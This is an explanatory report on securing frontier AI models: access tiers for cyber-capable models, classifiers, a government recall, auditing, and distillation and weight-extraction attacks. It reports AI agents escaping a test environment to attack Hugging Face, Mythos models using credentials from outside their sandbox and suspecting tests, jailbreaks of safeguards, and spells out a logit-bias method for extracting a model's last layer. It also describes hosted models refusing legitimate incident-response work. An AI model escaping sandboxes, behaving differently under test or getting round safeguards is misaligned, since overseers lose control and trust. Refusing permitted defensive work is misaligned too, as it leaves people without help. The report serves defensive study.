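Thiergart and colleagues include research secrets among the things to protect, and their ban on microphones would apply wherever staff work with those secrets. But if researchers could discuss new training methods only in windowless rooms with people who have the right clearance, they would have fewer chance conversations, and some might leave for a competitor. According to the Reuters investigation, both OpenAI and Anthropic have kept a fairly open research culture partly to attract staff.

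### Official standards

No government requires AI companies to follow either of the 2026 designs, and RAND (2024) described its five levels as guidelines, not requirements. IAPS, which consulted 21 experts, found no security standard written specifically for AI data centres and urged the US government to have one developed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for training the strongest models are a distinct kind of infrastructure because they hold an unprecedented concentration of value and attract attacks from states and sophisticated insiders.

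The SL5 draft fills part of this gap with official documents written for other purposes. Apart from the rules for secret rooms, it draws mainly on SP 800-53, a catalogue of security measures from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft quotes measures from it and adds what an AI company would have to do differently, so a company that already follows the catalogue can see what is new.

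NIST published the first draft of its own guidance for AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July 2026. The draft starts from NIST's existing advice for supercomputers, which also connect large numbers of processors over fast networks. It describes how AI data centres differ, identifies the main threats and gives basic recommendations. NIST accepted public comments until 25 September and intends the document as groundwork for later guidelines.

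The guidance is voluntary for private companies and covers only the computing environment (machines, software, storage and networks). It leaves out the site, the building, power and cooling, suppliers and staff, which NIST plans to address in a related project. It therefore doesn't cover shielded rooms or staff vetting, which take up much of the SL5 draft. A company that wanted to start constructing an SL5 data centre in time for 2028 would have to choose its building and begin vetting staff before NIST had finished its guidance on either.

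## Restricted access to Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Shielded rooms and limits on outbound data don't stop a customer with a valid account from using a model to break into someone else's network. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each developed models that were unusually good at such attacks. The same skills help defenders find and fix flaws in their own software, so both companies let vetted organisations use abilities that they blocked for everyone else.

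### One Claude model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. They could then fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

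Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that other organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that by early June it had expanded the group to more than 200 companies and governments. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that new partners had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. Otherwise, an attacker could use the model by breaking into a careless partner's account.

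On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to its existing partners. Anthropic explained at the launch that they are the same model with different safeguards. When someone asks Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity restrictions for Mythos 5.

Anthropic kept this arrangement for versions 5.1 and 5.2. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on one test of scientific research tasks. The safeguards therefore lowered performance very little on that test.

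Since August, some customers have also had indirect access to Mythos through Claude Security, a tool for businesses on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. It uses Mythos to scan a customer's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much less risky than direct access, because users can't steer the model towards writing an attack. But attackers can also use a list of flaws. Anthropic intends the tool for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy open-source code into a private repository.

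### OpenAI's staged release of Astra

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra for similar reasons. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company couldn't rule out "critical" cyber abilities, the top level in its safety policy. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, told reporters Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

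OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to limit its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a group of testers at first. Customers of Daybreak Blue, the part of OpenAI's Daybreak programme for defenders, would get that access next. Daybreak Red is for authorised attacks, such as penetration tests, in which people break into a system with its owner's permission to find weak points. In November, OpenAI gave selected Daybreak Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra further trained to find vulnerabilities, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

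OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards for GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which summarises reporting by CyberScoop. Someone who stole Astra's weights would therefore have a very dangerous model but not the extra training that went into GPT-6 Cyber, whereas someone who stole Fable's weights would also have Mythos, since the two are the same model.

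### Checking who is asking

A customer who wants the less restricted versions has to prove who they are before sending any requests. Anthropic had a single level of special access for security professionals until October 2026, when it introduced three tiers and moved the Glasswing partners into the highest. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
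|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming vulnerabilities | Penetration testing, writing programs that exploit flaws | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Maximum number of users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

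Individuals show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their registration number. A penetration-testing firm that applies for Red Team Access needs evidence of its work, such as a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without an accreditation can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, employs two certified testers, publishes information about its services and can supply a recent report, contract or client reference. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government.

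These checks establish an applicant's identity and experience but not their intentions. A certified tester could still attack a network without permission, and Anthropic usually can't ask the network's owner. In-house teams must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI has added automatic checks on whether GPT-6 Cyber's behaviour matches what the user has permission to do, but these also depend on accurate information about that permission.

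### Keys, permissions and usage limits

Approval doesn't automatically give everyone in a large organisation access. Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan choose which employees get it, and API customers assign it to a separate workspace. If an organisation exceeds its tier's limit, either 25 or 75 users, all its API workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users.

Anyone who copies a customer's API key can pretend to be that customer, so a criminal with a key for Mythos could bypass the identity checks entirely. Anthropic therefore requires keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days and will stop accepting them for that tier on 15 December 2026. Red Team and Specialized customers already have to turn off API keys in their workspaces. Anthropic recommends that the customer's own cloud service verify each program's identity, after which the program receives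 a temporary credential. By default, OpenAI also restricts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber to networks it has approved, so a thief would have to break into one of those networks as well as steal the credential.

Usage limits do less to prevent this kind of misuse. Two of Anthropic's subscription plans let customers use up to half of their weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined, after which they can pay for more. This limit saves computing capacity and might slow an attacker who wants to scan thousands of programs, but it doesn't help much if a single answer contains a working attack.

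### Screening requests and answers

Anthropic chose to make the classifiers that screen Fable 5's requests and answers too strict rather than too lenient. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin". The classifiers block even requests that are probably harmless and let through only those that look clearly safe. Someone who finds a small gap in the safeguards then usually gets only an answer that would otherwise have been blocked as a precaution.

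A wide margin annoys legitimate users. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It has since narrowed the restrictions, and in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the newer safeguards are just as robust, but users have no independent evidence of this.

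When Anthropic blocks a request to Fable, a weaker model answers instead. With Astra, OpenAI may ask users of ChatGPT or its coding tool Codex to review a flagged action, but a task sent through the API stops. Axios reports that this can happen even when the task is unrelated to cybersecurity. If an agent has been working unattended for hours, a false alarm could waste the whole job.

Hosting also lets a provider secretly make answers worse. Anthropic did this at first when people used Fable 5 to help build highly capable AI. After developers and researchers objected strongly, Anthropic agreed to notify users whenever it refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model, as *Behold Mythos!* recounts. Customers can't inspect the system, so they depend on the provider to keep such promises.

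The classifiers are hard to defeat but not impossible. Before Fable 5's release, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour, and didn't find one. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The National CIO Review's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of:

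1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 59%

Real attempts aren't independent, because similar prompts tend to fail for the same reason. Still, people who can keep trying have a much better chance of succeeding, so the provider needs to detect repeated attempts and stop them.

### Logging, review and suspension

Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for Mythos and Fable for 30 days by default. The records help the company find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. To protect customers' privacy, it logs each time an employee looks at the data. If it finds activity that violates its policies, it can narrow or withdraw a customer's special access at any time.

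Some customers are exempt from data retention. For others, Anthropic is preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which customers store the records on infrastructure they control and automatic monitoring checks them there. This should satisfy many companies that can't send their data elsewhere, although human investigators may find it harder to follow up on a warning.

Anthropic's verification programme normally requires human review of automatic safety warnings. Anthropic says that Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support this, although AWS staff may review stored conversations with Fable. So for now, the programme on Bedrock is open only to organisations with a data retention exemption, even though investigators are least able to examine those customers' conversations.

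Almost all these controls require the weights to stay on machines run by the provider or a cooperating company. A developer could check people's identities before letting them download a model, but it couldn't control who they shared it with. Only the refusals the developer trained into the model come with the weights, and those are fairly easy to remove.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after its public release. On the afternoon of 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* attributes to the Department of Commerce. It prohibited all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users.

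The directive didn't explain the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

Anthropic answered that this was routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and the small Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an equivalent demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government had the report and could repeat the tests. If Anthropic was right, attackers could still get everything in the report from other models after the withdrawal. The government may have feared that further work with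 the same technique would reveal more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic's comparisons couldn't rule that out.

Customers lost access to Fable 5 with almost no warning. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reports that the developer Simon Willison watched his API calls stop working. Vercel, which offers many AI models through a single service, suspended Fable 5 for all its customers and couldn't say whether it would return. Most customers could switch to a weaker Claude model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that businesses might also need their own controls, because foreign employees can reach a restricted model indirectly through a company's software.

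Mythos 5, the less restricted version, returned first. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to restore it to a set of US organisations, probably because Anthropic knew exactly who they were. The government lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming, so some users got back a slightly less useful model.

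The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious a flaw must be to justify a recall. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process, but it argued that no company can prevent every narrow jailbreak and that recalling models over them would stop almost all new releases. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a draft scale for judging jailbreaks. The draft criteria are how much ability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work a real attack would still take, and how easily others could find it.

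By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on added ability. A shared scale would make such arguments easier to settle, but companies that sell models have a reason to set a high threshold for recalls.

### When the safeguards blocked the defenders

In July 2026, hosted models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems because the log was full of attack commands, so its staff turned to an open-weight model. It is hard to tell from the text of such a log alone whether the victim or the attacker submitted it.

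The attackers were OpenAI's AI agents, which had escaped from an internal test environment. Fortune (2026) reports that they involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. OpenAI's checks on its customers therefore did not hinder the attack, while similar checks at hosted services delayed the victim's response.

OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them had faced high refusal rates from the leading models. Anthropic's Defense Access now explicitly covers incident response and malware analysis, the work Hugging Face needed to do.

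These schemes would help a company in Hugging Face's position only if it joined before the attack, because Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Hugging Face finished its analysis in hours. Anthropic warns that approved customers can still be blocked when doing permitted work. Unless the company had a data retention exemption, Anthropic would also keep the log for 30 days, including any stolen credentials in it. The company would have to replace those credentials anyway, but the log may contain other secrets that the company can't replace.

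A company can lose access even after being approved. If the attack had come in the second half of June, a company relying on Mythos 5 might have found the model switched off by government order. A company that may need AI in an emergency should therefore keep an open-weight model ready on its own machines, even if it normally uses a better hosted one.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of a TechCrunch report. Their argument is strongest for work that open models can already do, because blocking it hinders only those who follow the rules, and weaker for work that only the best closed models can do. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber helped develop exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating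 system used on most servers, and that 588 were previously unknown. If open models can't match that, keeping GPT-6 Cyber away from attackers gives defenders time to fix the flaws.

Small organisations are the most likely to go without access, since they often have neither security certificates nor staff to apply. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources. The subsidy helps with the cost, but an organisation still has to pass the checks.

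### What auditors can't learn from queries

Independent auditors need different access from customers because they want to find out what a model could do as well as what it usually does. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors can't do this properly if they can only send queries and read the answers. They can't try every possible prompt, so they may never see a rare but serious failure.

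Access to the weights gives auditors better methods. They can calculate how small changes to a prompt affect the answer and use this to search efficiently for prompts that cause failures. They can also examine the model's internal calculations, or train it further to see whether it still has abilities that safety training only suppressed. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have information about the training data, the development process and the company's own tests. Auditors can do all this without the weights leaving the company, either by working on its premises or by using an interface that gives them access to the internal calculations.

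Ordinary queries to Fable, the public version, can mislead an auditor because Opus 4.8 answers most questions about hacking, and its answers reveal little about the stronger model. An auditor with access to Mythos avoids that problem, but the model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running software). Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5.

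That looks like a large improvement. However, suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in the outputs of Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 than in those of any other recent Claude model. Anthropic admits this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. An auditor can't tell from the answers alone how much of the improvement would remain outside a test. Studying the models' internal calculations might help, though the methods for doing so are still imperfect.

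In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. Some questions can only be answered with that kind of access. Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to METR's 5 November assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, couldn't have determined this just by sending prompts to Claude, because the speedup depends on how Anthropic's staff work and what they produce.

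Each evaluator given access to the weights is another person a spy could bribe or deceive. Under a standard like the SL5 draft, evaluators would need the same background checks as employees and couldn't handle the weights alone. Their independence is also at risk if access depends on a voluntary pledge, because a company could respond to a critical report by not inviting the evaluators back.

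## Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can copy some of what a model can do by becoming a customer, saving the model's answers and training its own model on them. Limits on outbound data don't prevent this, because the answers are what customers pay for and they take up little space. Sixteen million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 64 gigabytes, a small fraction of the size of a model with several terabytes of weights.

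Outsiders can use a model's answers to recover a few of its weights or to copy its abilities. Researchers have calculated weights from the numbers that some APIs used to return along with the text. Another model can learn the abilities by imitating the answers, without containing any of the original's weights.

### Calculating a model's last layer

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues extracted the last layer of two commercial OpenAI models for less than $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). They believe they were the first to obtain precise information of this kind from a language model through its API.

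The last layer turns an internal list of numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to choose it. The internal list is much shorter than the list of scores. In LLaMA 65B, an early open-weight model from Meta, it has 8,192 numbers, while the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The layer multiplies the internal list, *x*, by a table of weights, *W*:

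scores = *W* × *x*

Suppose the internal list had only two numbers and the vocabulary had five tokens. *W* would have two columns of five weights, and every list of scores would be some amount of the first column plus some amount of the second. Someone who had collected two lists of scores, neither a multiple of the other, could reproduce the list from any other prompt by adding some amount of each, so they could conclude that the internal list has two numbers.

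The same method works on a real model. The attacker sends thousands of random prompts, collects the list of scores for each, and counts how many of the lists are independent. Because of rounding errors, no list is an exact mixture of the others, so the attacker uses a standard calculation, singular value decomposition, to measure how much each further independent component contributes, and looks for a sharp drop. For Pythia-1.4B, whose internal list has 2,048 numbers, the drop came at 2,047. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions, but the drop came at 757, and closer examination showed that the model uses only 757 of them.

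This calculation also reveals *W*, but in a scrambled form. In the small example, someone could replace the two columns with two different mixtures of them and adjust the internal numbers to compensate. In general, for any invertible table of numbers *G*:

(*W* × *G*) × (*G*⁻¹ × *x*) = *W* × *x*

Both versions produce the same scores, so an attacker can't tell from the scores alone which one the model contains. Carlini and colleagues found that further assumptions about the architecture narrow the possibilities, but they proved that an attacker can't recover *W* exactly from a standard transformer, the type of network used in current language models.

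Commercial APIs didn't return the full list of scores, so the attacker had to reconstruct it. OpenAI's API gave the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability, and it equals the token's score minus an amount that is the same for every token. Customers could also raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens, for example to stop the model from using a particular word. If an attacker added a large amount *B* to the scores of four unlikely tokens, those four would appear in the top five beside the token that was already the most likely. Subtracting one log-probability from another removes the shared amount:

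score of boosted token − score of top token = difference in their log-probabilities − *B*

Each query reveals four scores relative to the top one, and the attacker can work through the whole vocabulary. OpenAI's babbage model had an internal list of 2,048 numbers and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Collecting 2,048 complete sets of vocabulary scores would take about 26 million queries, but each query is a few tokens long, so the attack cost $12.

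| OpenAI model | Length of internal list | Cost of finding the length | Cost of extracting the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI approved the experiment in advance and confirmed all five lengths, but asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. The researchers extracted the layer only from ada and babbage and deleted the data afterwards.

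The last layer is a very small part of a large model. In LLaMA 65B, it has 32,000 × 8,192 weights, or about 262 million, which is 0.4% of the total. In DeepSeek-V3, it has about 0.9 billion out of 671 billion, or 0.14%. Nobody can run a model with only its last layer. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the earlier layers, which include steps that aren't simple multiplications. A competitor would probably care more about the length of the internal list, which gives a rough idea of how large the whole model is.

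OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. One defence is to forbid customers from adjusting scores and seeing log-probabilities in the same request, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack is still possible, because an attacker who can only adjust scores can find how much of a boost a token needs before the model chooses it. The best version of that method takes 3.7 queries per score instead of a quarter of a query. Removing score adjustment would stop every version in the paper, but developers use it to keep output within a fixed format or vocabulary.

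A second team found the same weakness independently at about the same time, so others might have found it too. Later research has mostly extended the theory. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) gives an efficient way to reproduce the behaviour of a class of simpler models, including hidden Markov models, which people used for language long before neural networks. That is more complete than recovering one layer, but the paper doesn't show how to get the remaining 99% of a commercial model's weights.

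### Training one model on another's answers

In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model, the teacher, and trains a weaker one, the student, to make the teacher's answers more probable. The student can differ from the teacher in size and architecture. It will resemble the teacher mainly on the kinds of tasks in its training data, so a company that wants a good coding model sends the teacher coding prompts.

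The teacher can also grade the student's attempts, so that the student learns from the grades, or write thousands of tasks for the student to train on.

Most distillation is uncontroversial. AI companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, as Google did for its robots. DeepSeek trained six small models on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, and R1's licence lets anyone else distil it too. The dispute is about companies that distil a competitor's hosted model in breach of the terms of service.

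### What Anthropic alleged in February 2026

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of copying Claude by collecting its answers to over 16 million prompts through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
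| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. It reported that the companies copying Claude got access through resellers that used large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

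The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which an honest developer could easily exceed. A limit on each account would therefore have done little, so Anthropic had to work out which accounts belonged together. It looked for shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and narrow, repetitive prompts that arrived tens of thousands of times. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours.

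Anthropic said it had high confidence in naming the three companies. It relied on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies that had seen the same activity. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The evidence is fairly specific, but Anthropic described it without publishing it, so outsiders can't check it.

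Other American companies have reported similar attempts. Google's threat intelligence team described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a student model might learn dangerous skills from harmless answers. For example, a student trained on many examples of ordinary programming and defensive security work may also get better at attacking computers, without inheriting the teacher's safeguards.

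Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's accusation within a long debate over "where fraud ends and industry standard practice begins". Using thousands of fake accounts to get around a ban is hard to defend, but training on another model's answers is less obviously wrong in itself, especially when AI companies trained their own models on huge amounts of text that other people wrote.

### Why the reasoning is worth more than the answer

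Before answering, a reasoning model writes out a series of steps called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. If the final answer to a maths problem is "204", the student learns very little from the answer alone. The trace might run to 2,000 tokens and show how the teacher divided up the problem, which approach failed and how it noticed a mistake. The student can learn from each of those steps and apply the same methods to other problems.

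*How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) cites several studies in which students trained on traces did much better than students trained on final answers. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open-weight model on just 1,000 carefully chosen questions with traces from a Gemini model, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, on competition maths. Google then stopped showing users Gemini's full traces, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* suggests that fear of distillation was the reason.

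Today OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all hide or summarise most of their models' reasoning. In several tests during 2026, researchers got around this.

To avoid storing a model's hidden reasoning during long conversations, the companies encrypted it and sent it to the customer's software, which returned it with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues found in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) that the encrypted text often worked in other conversations, in other customers' accounts and with other models from the same company. The researchers could give a strong model's encrypted reasoning to a weaker model with fewer safeguards and get the weaker model to write it out. As of July 2026, this worked with models from all three companies, though other Claude models could not read Claude Fable 5's reasoning.

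Panfilov and colleagues had no original traces for comparison, so they couldn't prove that the recovered text was exact, but its length closely matched the number of reasoning tokens the companies reported. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the same approach on GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the lengths agreed to within about 1% for more than 99% of traces.

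The flaw also endangered customers' privacy. Developers sometimes publish logs of their work with a model without knowing what the encrypted parts contain. Panfilov and colleagues decoded 315,320 encrypted blocks from public logs and found 182 credentials, such as passwords and API keys, and 367 pieces of personal information.

Better encryption would fix that flaw, but other ways to copy a model would remain. *Hidden Thoughts Are Not Secret* (2026) examines whether a model that won't reveal its hidden reasoning when asked will still write similar reasoning in its visible answer. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* describes a method that needs no hidden text. The method trains a separate model to infer a plausible trace from the answer and the short summary, then trains the student on these reconstructions. It transferred some of the reasoning ability of GPT-5.4 mini to a small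 open-weight model. The reconstructions don't have to match the original reasoning, because the student only needs examples of steps that lead to a good answer.

A provider can also alter its model's answers to make them less useful for training. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* argues that such defences fail once the copier trains the student further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results on practice tasks.

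### Anthropic's defences of October 2026

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports "early evidence" that new measures have cut the data that copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The measures combine automatic screening, action against the accounts involved and restrictions on hidden reasoning.

The first group of measures addresses the kind of weakness that Panfilov and colleagues found. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, older Claude models with weaker safeguards can no longer read the reasoning of recent ones. Only the organisation that made the original request can reuse Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning. API accounts created since 31 August can't change certain earlier parts of a conversation when they use Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.

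Anthropic also screens requests with a two-stage classifier trained to recognise direct and disguised attempts to extract reasoning. Testers inside and outside the company looked for ways to bypass it, and Anthropic fixed the weaknesses they found. The company compares the classifier's robustness to that of the safeguards meant to stop models from helping people build biological weapons, and says its false-positive rate is below 0.1%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

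Even a rate that low can affect many honest customers if attacks are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is an attempt to extract reasoning, and that the 0.1% applies to individual requests. A million requests would then include 100 real attempts and produce about 1,000 false alarms. Most blocked requests would be innocent, although any particular honest request would still have at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of being blocked.

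Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, in some cases less than two hours after a campaign began. It limits how much persistent abusers can use Claude, and since 24 September it has charged for some blocked requests, which makes it more expensive for an attacker to make the thousands of attempts needed to find a gap in the classifier.

OpenAI has reported a similar improvement. It tested whether automated attackers could recover the hidden reasoning behind an earlier answer. They succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about 500 attempts per success instead of about two.

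### How much the copying mattered

Anthropic measured the 90 to 99% figure itself, and nobody has audited it. The figure describes the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extracted. Anthropic can count these only where it recognises the copying, so extraction by a method it didn't know about wouldn't affect the figure. KultureGeek adds that some copiers may have moved to other providers. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that Anthropic doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques.

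A student model that gets 99% less data also doesn't necessarily learn 99% less. A company that had been collecting 3.4 million traces, the same as the number of exchanges alleged against Moonshot, would still get 34,000. Muennighoff and colleagues needed only 1,000 for competition maths. Training a coding agent that can work for hours probably takes far more, so the new defences may matter most for the abilities that Anthropic's competitors are keenest to copy.

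The same uncertainty applies to how much Chinese models have gained from Claude. Anthropic claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models. It uses this claim to defend US restrictions on chip exports, which it has long supported and which would look less effective if Chinese companies were catching up through their own research. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are a tiny amount of text compared with the 14.8 trillion tokens it used for V3's initial training, but the experiment with 1,000 traces shows that the amount of text doesn't reliably indicate its effect.

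Comparing two models' outputs can hint at whether one was trained on the other's answers. Panfilov and colleagues started Moonshot's Kimi K3 with the opening line of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning on a physics problem. K3's visible answer then began with the same heading and almost the same sentences as Claude's. One would expect this if K3 had trained on Claude's answers, but it is a single example, and the researchers had given K3 the first line. K3 might instead have picked up Claude's style from text that other people had published online.

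In October, Anthropic named Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, as another example. Zhipu makes GLM-5.3, the successor to the model that Hugging Face used to analyse the attack on its systems. Published accounts differ on what Anthropic established. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that Zhipu extracted hacking abilities from leading American models, while a Reuters report in The Straits Times says only that Zhipu tried to distil Claude. Zhipu didn't immediately respond to Reuters.

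The Tribune also reports that a US government centre judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. That assessment is good evidence of GLM-5.3's ability, but it can't show how much of that ability came from Claude. According to KultureGeek, the US government has also accused Moonshot of copying an Anthropic model's abilities for Kimi K3.

It isn't clear which law would apply. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that "theft" is the wrong word, because the copier never breaks in to take the weights or source code. Copyright doesn't fit well either, because it may protect a model's software, but distillation doesn't copy the software. The remaining grounds for a claim are the terms of service and the use of fraudulent accounts, and an American company may find it hard to enforce a contract against a company in China that bought access through a reseller.

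Just Security bases the case for government action on national security instead, because the abilities could reach the Chinese military and intelligence services regardless of who owns the rights to them. Anthropic described a related danger in October, when it said that queries to Moonshot's Kimi models had reached Claude, including one linked to the Chinese military that asked for an analysis of surveillance video. Claude's own answer would have been enough in that case, without anyone training a copy.

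### What honest customers lose

Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent copying also affects customers who never try to copy it. They have a harder time finding out why the model gave a wrong answer, or noticing that it reached a right one by a bad argument. A summary helps, but it may leave out the step where the mistake occurred. Academic researchers also lose material for studying how models reason.

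Restricting scores and log-probabilities is a smaller loss for most people, who never see them. But developers can use these values to decide when to send an uncertain answer to a person for review.

In February, Anthropic tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because those copying its models had used these routes most often to set up fake accounts. Students and new companies may be among the customers with the least paperwork to prove who they are.

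Clubic reports that several developers had to change their software to work with the new limits on conversations and reasoning. Anthropic may also charge honest customers for requests it blocked by mistake. It says it charges for refusals only where the filter's error rate is below 0.1%, so the bill will usually be small, but even a small charge for a refusal is likely to annoy people.

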